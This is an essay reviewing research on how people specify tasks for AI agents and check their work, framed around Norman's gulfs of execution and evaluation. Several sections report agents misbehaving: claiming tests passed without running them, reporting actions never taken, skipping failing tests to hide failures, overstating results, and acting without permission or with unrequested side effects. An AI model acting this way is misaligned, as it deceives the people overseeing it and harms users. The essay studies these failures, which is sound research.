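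In Subramonyam and colleagues' main example, someone types "Write a toast for Taylor" and gets a toast. The request doesn't mention that Taylor is a best friend who is retiring and plays golf, or that the toast should be funny and last about five minutes. To include these details, the user has to plan the toast without writing it. The researchers call this envisioning, and define the gulf of envisioning as the distance between a person's first intentions and a prompt (the typed request) that anticipates how to get a good result from the model. They recognise that envisioning is tiring and that people can reasonably skip it when any adequate toast will do.

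The gulf has three parts. The first, the capability gap, is the difficulty of deciding what to ask the system to do, given what it can do. A traveller might say, "List some hotels near the conference," and then compare them and book one by hand, unaware that the agent could do this too. People can also ask for too much. Norman warned that people tend to assume a machine that recognises spoken words also understands language fully.

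In their introduction, Subramonyam and colleagues define this gap as the problem of setting goals that the model can accomplish. Later they describe it as the problem of saying how to carry out a task, such as which points to keep when cutting two pages to one. Only the first problem depends on knowing the system. People can struggle with the second even if they know the system perfectly, because they do many things without being able to describe how.

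The instruction gap concerns wording. Suppose the traveller says, "Find me a central hotel," meaning close to the conference centre, and the agent looks in the old town. The traveller knows what they want and the agent could have found it, but the word "central" didn't make it clear. Subramonyam and colleagues add that small changes in wording can change a model's output a lot. This gap has probably narrowed the most since 2024, because models have become better at interpreting loose wording.

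The intentionality gap appears when the agent answers. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to plan a free day in Vienna, and it proposes a museum, lunch and a concert. The plan sounds fine, but the traveller hasn't thought about what would make it a good day. They have little to compare the plan with, so they find it hard to say whether the agent could do better, or how. People also tend to fixate on the first solution they see, so the traveller may move lunch to another restaurant without ever considering a day outside the city.

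According to Subramonyam and colleagues, the intentionality gap comes from the user's unclear intentions, while the gulf of evaluation comes from unclear feedback. This distinction narrows Norman's gulf, which always included judging the result against the goal, however vague. The letter-writer's first intention, to improve the letter's appearance, is as vague as wanting a nice day in Vienna.

The editor had no command for "improve", so the letter-writer had to decide on block paragraphs before touching the file. The gulf of execution was a nuisance, but it made people decide what they wanted. An agent will act on a vague request, so the user can skip that decision.

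Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, report that people still leave necessary details out of their requests. They cite a 2023 study, which can't show how often this happens with current agents. They argue that narrowing the gulf of envisioning will require both easier ways to guide models and models that understand their users better. An agent that knew the traveller was a light sleeper could have ruled out the nightclub without being told to. It would have more trouble with the free day, because the traveller may not have a preference yet.

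### Specification, process and validation

Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) divide the problem differently in *Interactive AI Alignment*. They observe that people used to choose operations, such as deleting a word, but now describe the outcome they want and leave the operations to the system. The user and the system therefore have to agree on what to make and how to make it, and the user has to check the result. Each of these three tasks has its own gulf. The examples below use the request "Write a TODO app".

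| Gulf | What the user has to do | Norman's gulf | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Agree with the system on what it will make | Execution | The system says it will write the app in JavaScript and HTML, and that users will be able to add and delete items |
| Process | Understand or control how the system makes it | Mostly execution, partly evaluation | The system says which code libraries and coding style it will use |
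| Validation | Verify the result and, if necessary, understand it | Evaluation | The user runs the app in a safe test environment and reads comments in the code |

When a person delegates a task, the agent takes over specifying and executing the actions. The process gulf, the least familiar of the gulfs, arises when the person tries to take back some of that work. For example, a traveller might want the agent to book only through the hotel's own website. Knowing how the agent did the work can also help the person judge the result, which is why Terry and colleagues place this gulf partly under evaluation.

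They don't think people should settle everything in advance. If a wrong guess costs almost nothing, it may be quicker to let the system guess and then correct it. If an action is expensive, dangerous or irreversible, the user should be able to confirm the system's interpretation first, which is close to what Norman said about permission. A rough rule for any single detail is to state it in advance when

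time to state it < chance of a wrong guess × time to put it right

Suppose it takes 5 seconds to mention a detail, the agent guesses wrong one time in 20, and a wrong guess takes a minute to fix. Leaving the detail out loses 3 seconds on average, so the user may as well say nothing. If the detail is whether the room must be refundable, and a wrong guess means an hour of arguing with the hotel, leaving it out loses 3 minutes on average, and the user should mention it. This comparison only helps with details that the user thinks of.

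### Are these gulfs impossible to close?

Terry and colleagues say that Norman's gulfs "were meant to be addressable" by good design, but that each of their own three gulfs may be theoretically impossible to bridge fully once a system is advanced enough. They give a different reason for each gulf, and some of the reasons are stronger than others.

For specification, they argue that a very general system may have too many uses, some of them unforeseen, to list them all for the user. That is probably true, but it was also true of UNIX, whose experts didn't know all its commands. The traveller needs to know whether the agent can book a quiet room, but doesn't need to know about its unrelated abilities. Still, the argument does show that users will sometimes miss a capability that would have helped them.

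For process, the reason is that even experts can't interpret the inner workings of modern neural networks. Terry and colleagues also note that people often don't need such low-level detail to exercise meaningful control, which weakens this reason. They describe a spreadsheet tool by Liu and colleagues that turns a request into code and the code into plain-language steps. The user can edit the steps, and the tool writes new code to match. The steps show what the code will do, though not how the model came up with it, and participants found them useful for understanding and debugging the code. Norman's sailor similarly managed with a rough picture of what a rudder does to the water.

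The case for validation is the strongest. A system may produce work beyond the user's expertise, or more than anyone can read. Terry and colleagues point out that checking the correctness of arbitrary code is undecidable, which means no single procedure can give the right answer for every program. But this limit also applies to programs that people write, and it doesn't prevent anyone from proving a particular program correct.

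They also cite the Kepler conjecture, a statement about the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees reviewed Thomas Hales's machine-assisted proof for four years and could not certify it. Hales later led a project that checked the whole proof with proof-checking software and finished in 2014. This example suggests that people can sometimes validate what they can't check by reading. It also supports the distinction Terry and colleagues draw between verifying a result and understanding it, since understanding is a much stronger requirement. The traveller can verify a room's price and location without knowing why the agent chose it.

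What a user can verify also depends on the request. A user who asks for "a room under €150 within ten minutes' walk" can check the result in a minute, but one who asks for "the best room in Vienna" would have to repeat the search, and even that might not be enough. This difficulty has little to do with how advanced the agent is.

The claim is therefore plausible if "fully" means completely, but then it hardly distinguishes the new gulfs from Norman's, because nobody completely closed those either, as he found with his refrigerator. Terry and colleagues say specification succeeds when the user is "reasonably certain" that the system has understood. Users can now reach that point for a great many tasks. The claim is stronger for work that the user couldn't have done and can't independently test.

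### Two words and sixty decisions

Some of the best recent evidence on short requests comes from *Bridging Gulfs in UI Generation through Semantic Guidance* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of services that turn a written prompt into a working user interface. If someone asks for a "professional dashboard" and gets a dark theme, they can't tell whether the system took "professional" to mean dark, copied a common pattern or made an arbitrary choice.

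To find out what such a request leaves open, Park and colleagues analysed 907 pieces of prompting advice from six services. They sorted the information a user might provide into four levels:

- Product: what it is, who will use it and why.
- Design system: style, colour, typography, visual properties such as spacing, mood and tone of voice.
- Feature: what a screen does, what it contains and how it organises the content.
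- Component: the type, interactivity, state, content and properties of each part, such as a button.

A rough count shows how many decisions a two-word prompt omits. The first three levels contain 12 kinds of decision, and each component adds 5, so a single screen with ten components involves 12 + 5 × 10 = 62 decisions. The prompt "Professional dashboard" settles at most two of them, the product and its style, and leaves at least 60 to the system.

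Nobody cares about all 60. But suppose a user cares about ten, and the system's choice for each has a 95 per cent chance of being acceptable. If the choices are independent, the chance that all ten are acceptable is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

So a system that is nearly always right about each detail would still produce something the user wants to change four times out of ten. If it were right about each detail 99 per cent of the time, this would fall to about one in ten. Better guesses can therefore greatly help people who write short prompts.

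Park and colleagues built a tool that sorts a prompt into these categories, points out missing or conflicting ones and suggests values. After generating the interface, it also lists the choices that the system made on its own. Fourteen practitioners, most of them designers, used both this tool and an ordinary chat interface that could improve their prompts. The same model generated the designs in both cases. Participants then rated their experience from 1 to 7, with these average results:

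| Rating | Chat | Structured tool |
|---|---|---|
| Helped to think the design through | 3.93 | 6.14 |
| Could express what they intended | 4.64 | 5.93 |
| Could interpret the output | 3.86 | 5.93 |
| Could modify it easily | 3.71 | 6.00 |
| Result matched their goal | 4.86 | 5.64 |

All these differences were statistically significant, but the last was the smallest and only just reached the usual threshold (p = .045), which is weak evidence in a study with ten such measures. The participants felt much surer that they had thought about the design, but only a little surer that they had got the one they wanted. Park and colleagues didn't compare the quality of the designs, and the participants could probably guess which tool the researchers had made.

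The interviews help explain the ratings. Participants said the tool showed them what to specify and made them realise what they had forgotten to mention. One wanted a brighter design but did not know which colour to use, and applied the one the tool recommended. These people had more trouble deciding what they wanted than putting it into words. It is less clear that they ended up deciding for themselves. Another participant liked being able to "just accept good suggestions and move on", in which case the system still made the choice and the person approved it.

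Five of the 14 complained that when they asked for a correction in chat, other parts of the design changed too. One asked for a new top section and found that the buttons at the bottom had changed colour. Park and colleagues argue that the two gulfs make each other worse, because a user who doesn't understand why a design looks as it does will ask for the wrong change, and the result will be even harder to understand.

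### Has the gulf shrunk or moved?

Plain language has arguably just shrunk the gulf of execution. The semantic distance of "Book me a hotel near the conference" is very short. The traveller no longer has to translate the request into filters and forms, and no similar work has replaced that translation. Someone who would accept any decent room has hardly any gulf left to cross.

The other reading is that the gulf has moved to deciding what one wants and stating it. The toast and the dashboard support this, since in both cases the system could do the work but the person hadn't decided what it should be. But "moved" is misleading, because the letter-writer already had to do this in 1986. It stands out now because the user has less else to do, just as checking became most of the job once a rule had renamed the 500 photographs.

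Delegating makes some decisions harder, though. A traveller who books a room by hand doesn't need to think of every relevant question beforehand, because some come up on the website. For example, it shows a refundable rate beside a cheaper one, and the traveller discovers a preference on seeing the two prices. Subramonyam and colleagues make the similar point that doing a task oneself reminds people of steps they would leave out of a description. A traveller who delegates the booking must think of refunds before sending the request, or else learn the refund terms from the receipt.

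The gulf has shrunk most for people who already know what they want or don't mind which result they get, and least for people with definite tastes that they discover only by looking at the options. This argument still rests mostly on examples. Subramonyam and colleagues offer a theory but don't measure the gulf, and Park and colleagues compared two ways of instructing the same system. Neither study compared the total effort of delegating a task with the effort of doing it by hand.

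An agent can restore some of the lost reminders by asking questions, such as whether the room must be refundable. It has to choose its questions carefully, because a user who had to answer 60 of them about a dashboard might prefer to design it without the agent.

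## Why is checking delegated work different from checking one's own?

A family of four wants to know whether an annual aquarium pass would cost less than day tickets. The children are 5 and 2, and the family expects to go four times in the year. In this invented example, a day ticket costs $30 for an adult and $20 for a child aged 3 to 12, and children under 3 get in free. An annual family pass costs $350 and admits all four.

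The parents ask an agent. It finds the right prices but misses the rule about under-3s, so it counts $20 a visit for the two-year-old.

| | Correct | Agent's working |
|---|---|---|
| Two adults | $60 | $60 |
| Child aged 5 | $20 | $20 |
| Child aged 2 | $0 | $20 |
| One visit | $80 | $100 |
| Four visits | $320 | $400 |
| Annual family pass | $350 | $350 |
| Cheaper option | Day tickets, by $30 | Pass, by $50 |

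The parents never see this table. They read that day tickets for four visits would cost $400 and the pass costs $350, so the pass would save them $50. If they take the advice, they spend $30 more than they needed to.

Nothing in the answer looks wrong. A parent who divides $400 by four gets $100 a visit, which is believable for a family of four. That price would be correct if adults paid $35, the older child paid $30 and the toddler went free. Many sets of prices give the same total, so the parents can't work back from the total to the mistake.

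They would learn even less from the recommendation alone. The mistake changes the advice only at four visits, because both calculations favour day tickets for three visits and the pass for five. A family planning five visits would have got good advice from the same faulty calculation, and would have had no reason to doubt the next one.

### What the person acting already knows

If a parent had priced the visit on the aquarium's website, the toddler's ticket would have come up without anyone thinking to ask about it. In Norman's stages, the parent forms an intention to price one visit and multiply by four, then specifies an action for each member of the family. For the two-year-old, this means finding the ticket category marked "under 3, free". After the last click, the basket shows $80. The parent sees the figure at once and knows what it means, having just entered two adults and two children,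 so the only step left is to make the comparison with $350.

A parent who delegated the question has much less information to check the answer with. They see the finished answer but not how the basket changed at each click. They may never see the price of a single visit, where the mistake is easiest to spot.

Interpretation is harder too. To work out what the $400 consists of, the parent has to reconstruct the agent's intention and actions: which prices it used, for which people, and from which page. Someone who had done the sum themselves would remember these details.

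At the last stage, evaluation, the parent compares the answer with the goal and must also check whether the agent was pursuing the same goal. The agent may have priced weekday tickets for a family that can only go on Sundays. This is another case of Norman's problem of level, since the agent can do the arithmetic correctly and still answer the wrong question.

People who do a task themselves can also correct mistakes along the way. A parent who picks a child's ticket for the toddler sees the basket jump from $80 to $100 and can undo that one click. A parent who delegates sees the $20 only as part of a total, repeated four times, and perhaps hours later. By then, like the owner of Norman's refrigerator, they may have forgotten exactly what they asked for.

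Doing the work personally does not guarantee that it is correct. A parent working by hand might also assume that the toddler pays. The students who programmed Gray and Fu's simulated video recorder made avoidable mistakes even though the right settings were in plain view. Someone reading an agent's work may even question an assumption that they would have made themselves without noticing. But people who delegate work lose information that they would have picked up without extra effort by doing it themselves.

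### How much one check has to cover

The parents can check the aquarium sum by redoing it, which takes a few minutes, but redoing longer work is impractical. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, use the term "run" for the stretch from a user's instruction to the outcome the user reads afterwards. A run can now include a great deal of work.

METR, which evaluates AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

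If a user spends ten minutes checking the result, each minute of checking covers six minutes of skilled work for a one-hour task, and 2 hours and 42 minutes for a 27-hour task. The check is necessary because a model fails about half the time on tasks at its time horizon. METR's 27-hour figure also comes from tasks with checkable answers, while much of what people delegate has no answer key.

### Four things to check

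Suppose the parents had added, "and buy whichever is cheaper." They would then have four things to check.

| What to check | Question | If all went well at the aquarium | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Is the result what the user wanted? | The family has the cheaper kind of ticket | The aquarium account and the price list |
| Report | Does the agent's account match what it did? | It said it used the official price list, and it did | A log of the pages it opened |
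| Conduct | Did it work in a way the user would have allowed? | It asked before paying | The log and the user's instructions |
| Side effects | What else changed? | Nothing | Potentially anywhere |

Any of these can go wrong while the others are fine. If the agent buys the pass and adds, "I counted both children at $20", the state is wrong but the report is accurate, and the parents would probably spot the mistake. The agent might instead buy the right tickets but falsely claim to have read the official price list. It might buy the right tickets and report accurately, but pay without asking. Or it might do everything the family asked, but the pass it buys might renew automatically next year for another $350.

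Someone who buys the tickets personally hardly needs these distinctions. They chose their own conduct, they need no report of it, and they know roughly what else they clicked. (A renewal box that comes already ticked can still catch anyone.)

### How accurate are agents' reports?

The best evidence on reports comes from programming. A coding agent leaves three records: the plans it states, a log of its actions that the surrounding software keeps automatically, and a final message about what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these records across 5,851 sessions by developers working on their own projects.

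The median session had 59 actions, such as opening a file or running a command, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. Much of this gap follows from how the researchers counted. They matched each claim to at most one action, so "I updated all twelve files" would count as one. Even a completely honest report with four claims could therefore account for at most four of 59 actions, or 7 per cent. The figure shows how much reports leave out, but a useful summary has to leave out a lot.

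Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave each report to a language model and asked it to reconstruct the kinds of action the agent had taken. The reconstructions scored an average of 0.20 out of 1. They instructed the model not to fill in steps that a competent agent would probably have taken, so an experienced developer might do better. Reports were only 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. Someone checking the work therefore can't treat a thin report as a warning that the code will need changes, because nearly all the reports are thin.

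Some claims had no support in the log. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the text of the test files without running any tests. Another reported creating a pull request (a proposal to merge new code) when it had only inspected existing work.

The study shows that agents make unsupported claims about their work, but it doesn't give a reliable rate. The researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found support for 36, but they drew these from the claims that simple matching rules couldn't place, so the sample isn't typical. The language model that judged such claims across the whole collection marked too many as supported, including 66 of the same 99.

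Its most interesting result concerns agents that depart from their plans. The researchers calculated an index for each session:

index = share of the report that fits the plan − share of the report that fits the log

Suppose an agent plans to read some code, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits but never runs the tests, then reports that it edited the code and ran the tests. The whole report fits the plan and half of it fits the log, so the index is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the index tended to rise as agents strayed further from their plans, with a rank correlation of 0.55. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always rose together.)

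Part of this relationship follows from how the index is calculated. If an agent carries out its whole plan in order, anything in the report that fits the plan must also fit the log, so the index can't rise above zero. The index can be positive only if the agent departs from the plan, but a departure doesn't guarantee a positive index. In the sessions with the largest departures, the reports did resemble the abandoned plan more than the log.

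This matters to anyone who approves an agent's plan and later reads its report. If parents had approved "check the age rules, then add up the prices," a report listing those steps would reassure them even if the agent had never opened the page with the age rules.

Agents have also overstated the results of much larger projects. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models tried to invent a training technique as good as one in a human paper they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but the models' write-ups overstated the results.

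At 15 per cent of the human method's gain, the agent's method would have raised a score from 50 to 51.5 if the human method had raised it to 60. Epoch could see the shortfall because it had the human result to compare with. People usually delegate a research question because they don't already have the answer, so they can't make that comparison.

### How the agent went about it

A user can be satisfied with the resulting state and still object to how the agent reached it. One programmer on Reddit described asking an agent to make some failing tests pass. The agent marked the tests to be skipped, so the failures no longer appeared, but the code was still broken.

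Mittal and colleagues found 6,623 complaints about agents' behaviour in Reddit posts and sorted them into 23 categories. The most common complaint was that an agent kept running without making progress (15 per cent), followed by ignoring an explicit instruction (13 per cent) and departing from the expected course of work, such as an approved plan (12 per cent). In 10 per cent of complaints, the agent reported actions it had never taken. These are shares of what people chose to post about. When the researchers surveyed 73 experienced users, the number who had met each kind of failure was unrelated to its ranking on Reddit.

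The survey also asked how serious each failure would be and how easy it would be to notice. Participants tended to rate the more serious failures as harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 across the 23 categories. The serious failures they thought they might miss included bypassing a security control and taking a drastic step without asking.

They were mostly judging from short written scenarios, so this doesn't measure what people actually miss. Users also can't reliably report how often they have met a hidden failure, because they can count only the ones they found out about.

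People's reactions to an agent's conduct can be quite separate from their view of its work. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, for five everyday tasks. Three of the tasks show the pattern, with average ratings out of 5:

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
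| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student. All 20 students named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part of the task, though most thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret". They conclude that users will often tolerate imperfect output, but not unauthorised actions that other people can see or nobody can undo.

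The second half of that conclusion has better evidence than the first. The other four tasks had average success ratings of 4.30 or more, so the students had little imperfect output to tolerate. The email had the lowest ratings for both success and trust, and its quality may explain some of the lost trust. All the students also used the same agent and did the tasks in the same order.

The word "unauthorised" also needs care, because the task was to write and send an email. One student acknowledged telling the agent to send it but still thought it should have waited, in case there was something to add or leave out. The student had authorised sending an email, but not this particular one. Similarly, the parents who say "buy whichever is cheaper" have agreed to a purchase, but may still want to see "family pass, $350" before the agent pays.

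### What else changed

In another task, the agent planned a two-day schedule. It gave its answer and also saved a file to the student's folder without mentioning the file, which surprised eight of the 20 students.

That file did no harm. *Repair as Representational Work* (Sato, 2026), a study of public accounts by people who had built things with AI tools, describes a more damaging case. Colban, who began with no programming experience, asked a tool to add an email service to an application. It did, but it also added a library for handling logins, which conflicted with the one the project already had, and Colban had to rebuild the application. Another developer's tool removed licence and documentation files while doing an unrelated task.

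Side effects are hard to check because people can't tell from their goal where to look. The parents asked for tickets, so they know to check the tickets, but nothing in their request would lead them to check a renewal setting. People who do a task themselves at least roughly remember what they touched. If they delegate it, they would have to search the log for an action they don't know exists, and the log of the median coding session has 59 entries.

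### Has the difficulty moved from execution to evaluation?

Sato argues that research on prompting and most of the resulting tools help people say what they want, which addresses the gulf of execution. In accounts such as Elgali's, however, the trouble often came later, when people tried to understand what they had got back. Elgali kept careful archives of prompts but understood only a small part of the code they produced.

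Sato uses Norman's stages to identify where people got stuck, and places both confirmed cases at the interpretation stage. Colban had all the code but couldn't read it, so couldn't find the fault or say what to change. Sajor, a graphic designer with no coding knowledge, got reviews from developer friends. One reviewer suggested descriptive class names, which Sajor successfully passed on to the tool. The same reviewer also commented on styling written directly into the code, but Sajor couldn't tell whether the problem was in the code or the upload.

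People can sometimes detect a fault without understanding the work. Elgali had told the tool to store money only as whole numbers, so when fractions appeared in the application, it was clear that the tool had dropped the rule. The aquarium mistake has no such symptom, and the family might discover it only at the entrance, from a sign saying that under-3s go free.

The evidence for Sato's argument is thin, as Sato acknowledges. It comes from 18 first-person written accounts, which include two confirmed cases of this kind of failure and one ambiguous case. One person did nearly all the analysis. Sajor's case could also count as a problem of execution, since the missing step was turning a comment into an instruction. Showing that difficulty has moved would require measuring both gulfs before and after, which isn't possible from these accounts.

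Sato also tested one explanation for the dropped rule, that a tool loses such rules when it rewrites the code. Sato gave two current chat models a similar rule, made a further request and then asked for the complete code. The rule survived in all 23 trials that Sato could judge, including those in which the model rewrote the whole file. So rewriting alone didn't make the models lose the rule, at least with one short file and a brief conversation. In two other trials, the model said it had kept the rule but didn't show the code, so Sato couldn't check the claim or count the trial either way.

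Ma and colleagues used a language model to label 73,093 Reddit posts about OpenClaw by what mattered to the writer and whether the writer had got it. People had mostly got what they valued when they described what the agent delivered, but not when they described supervising it. This fits the idea that the difficulty now lies in evaluation, but people have little reason to post about supervision that went smoothly.

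"Moved" can also mean either that checking has become a larger share of the job or that it has become harder. Looking up the aquarium's prices and adding them takes perhaps five minutes by hand. Asking an agent takes ten seconds, but a thorough check still takes about five minutes, because it means opening the price list and doing the sum. As with the 500 renamed photographs, checking has become most of the job without getting any harder. When users could have done a task themselves, checking the result should take at most about as much effort as doing the task again. That limit didn't apply to Colban, because reading the code took a skill that a person asking for an email service didn't have.

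## How well do people find errors in an agent's work?

The aquarium question comes from a study in which employees of a large technology company put it to an agent. Of their 12 completed attempts, 10 ended in a wrong answer.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied how 12 participants checked the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and can also run code and save files. One part of its screen shows the text of the trace, and another shows the live browser and screenshots of earlier moments. Users can edit the plan or take over the browser, and the agent needs their approval for anything irreversible.

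They ran three tasks at once, because the researchers wanted to see how people check an agent while their attention is divided.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant in the cart | 9 | 1 |
| Save a list of all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Compare annual aquarium passes with day tickets | 12 | 10 |

The one failure with the pizza shows how a trace can mislead. A participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, although the browser in the same interface showed only two.

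With the recipes, the agent usually failed to scroll down to the site's appetiser section, although its heading was visible. With the aquarium, it most often couldn't find the youth price and estimated it instead. This happened to six participants, and none of the three who noticed got to the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, whose residents pay different prices. Only two people noticed this, one because the agent had asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

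The table counts the results that person and agent reached together, not how well people detect errors, so an error that someone noticed but couldn't fix still counts as a failure. The estimated price gives a better idea of detection, at three out of six, but the sample is tiny.

The participants' habits explain some of the misses. Many looked mainly at the final answer, or looked further only if something in it seemed unlikely. This saves time but misses wrong numbers that are believable. Others had doubts but let them go. One saw that the agent wasn't using the official website, remarked that this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway. Nine of the 12 found the trace too long, too repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful steps.

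### Five recipes out of six

It was sometimes unclear what would count as an error. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of the six relevant tuna recipes and thought that was "probably good enough". Others changed the task once they saw results, adding dishes after reading the menu or asking for a different format after seeing the one they had requested. One person switched to comparing several vendors when the restaurant's website caused problems.

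The aquarium also charged different prices on different days. Three participants noticed, and they wanted to use the average price, the highest price and the weekend price respectively. The choice can change the advice. If the pass costs $350, four visits at an average of $85 make day tickets cheaper, while four at a weekend price of $90 make the pass cheaper. (These prices are invented.)

When users don't settle such details, the agent does, and not always consistently. Magentic-UI's assumption about whether a family lived in Washington depended on which price was easier to reach. It treated them as residents when it looked up prices for the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page, but as non-residents for the aquarium, where residents have to tick a box.

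Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues graded the attempts leniently, accepting any default the participant hadn't overruled. For their next two studies, they chose questions with right and wrong answers. This let them measure error detection, but it excluded cases where people work out what they want while looking at the result.

### Three summaries of a run

The second study tested whether a shorter account would help. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged the answers from runs that had already finished. The researchers made three kinds of summary by hand:

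- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The citation summary justified the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
- The specification listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and then the assumptions the agent had made.

A specification for the aquarium question might list "uses the price for a child of 5" as a requirement and "the family is not resident in Washington" as an assumption. The full trace was always available beside the summary.

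Each participant used each design to judge three answers, two wrong and one right. They also ranked the designs and the original Magentic-UI interface from 1 (best) to 4 by preference, and eight of them then ranked the same interfaces by how well each would help them check.

| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Average time per task | Preference rank | Checking rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
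| Flowchart | 39% | 391 s | 2.75 | 3.25 |
| Citation | 52% | 390 s | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| Specification | 65% | 525 s | 2.08 | 2.25 |
| Original interface | Not measured | Not measured | 3.00 | 2.00 |

When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." A flowchart encourages this kind of judgement. "Find the ticket prices, add them up, multiply by four" is a good plan for the aquarium question, and it looks the same whether or not the agent found the right prices.

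The specification drew attention to the details the answer depended on. One participant ranked it first because it showed what the agent couldn't find, while the other two designs made the result seem more certain than it was. But people also found the specification disconnected from what the agent had done. They went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart, and twice with the citation summary.

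These figures can't establish which design is best. Each percentage in the first column comes from 23 judgements, so the flowchart and the specification differ by only six judgements. Each design had its own set of questions, and the specification's may have been easier. People also spent about a third longer with the specification, which could account for some of its success.

People ranked the original interface last for preference but first for checking. They seem to have thought the detail would help them find errors but disliked using it.

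### Faster and surer, with as many errors missed

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement now had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the trace was inconclusive, or a red cross if something contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant passage and screenshot, with the important parts highlighted.

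Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes for each answer and could use the web freely.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval for g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when people found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
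| Confidence when people missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' g expresses a difference between two averages as a multiple of the usual variation between individual results. This makes it possible to compare effects on things as unlike as seconds and confidence ratings. Its formula is:

g = correction × (new average − old average) / standard deviation

The standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results are spread, was about 61.7 seconds for the time taken to find an error. Dividing the difference in times by this gives (229.6 − 270.8) / 61.7 = −0.67. Small samples tend to exaggerate effects, so this is multiplied by a correction of about 0.97, which gives g = −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

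The interval beside each g gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. The interval for time runs from a very large saving to a slight delay, so the interface probably helped people find errors faster. Across all the answers, not only the errors that people found, the interface saved an average of just 12 seconds.

The interval for confidence barely excludes zero. It is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the ratings as independent even though some came from the same people.

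In this sample, the new interface didn't help people catch more errors. The published averages imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with both the ordinary trace and the new interface. Accuracy rose from 73 to 77 per cent only because people wrongly rejected two fewer correct answers with the new interface.

With only 24 chances to find an error, 11 misses are consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 28 to 65 per cent, so a useful improvement could easily have gone undetected. Samples of 12 are good for discovering that people miss errors and how they do it, and they can reveal very large effects, but they can't show that an interface makes no difference.

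The participants' behaviour may partly explain the similar scores. Many did the task themselves in the browser, which would have helped them equally with either interface. Others checked the parts that were easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere.

The ticks may also have done some harm. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick even if the trace wrongly recorded it as met. That was a realistic choice, because a summary built from a trace will repeat the trace's errors. The new interface made it easier to judge the work from the agent's account, but this narrows the gulf of evaluation only if the account is true.

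Hutchins and colleagues linked the feeling of directness to how little effort an interface takes to use. In this study, checking took less effort and people felt surer of their answers, but their confidence rose most when they were wrong. An interface can therefore make evaluation feel easier without making it more accurate.

The second study used runs from GPT-4o, and the third used runs from GPT-5. Both models are well behind today's, so the studies provide little evidence of how often agents now make mistakes. Errors may also become harder to find as models improve, since those that remain will be rarer and perhaps less obvious.

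### A bug that passes the checks

A larger experiment followed programmers step by step to see where their checking failed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each do six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The researchers had rigged the agent so that in two tasks its code was correct, in two it had an error that made the built-in checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect, an error that the checks didn't catch. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions and might miss some requirements.

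They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. The rest of their attempts ended at different points:

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the built-in checks alone | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
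| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

One task was to total a member's approved charges, refunds and cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this. But with a $50 charge and a $50 refund, the program gives a balance of $50 instead of zero.

In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced any evidence that could have revealed the defect. Participants had such evidence but misread it in only five. This complicates the idea of a gulf of evaluation, because most of these people never had a revealing result to interpret. They first had to think of something that might be wrong and then devise a test for it, which are problems of execution. Norman's letter-writer also had to act again before judging the new paragraphs, but knew what to do.

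This is also why more information may not help. The participants could read all the code and requirements and run any example they liked, but they had no reason to try a refund.

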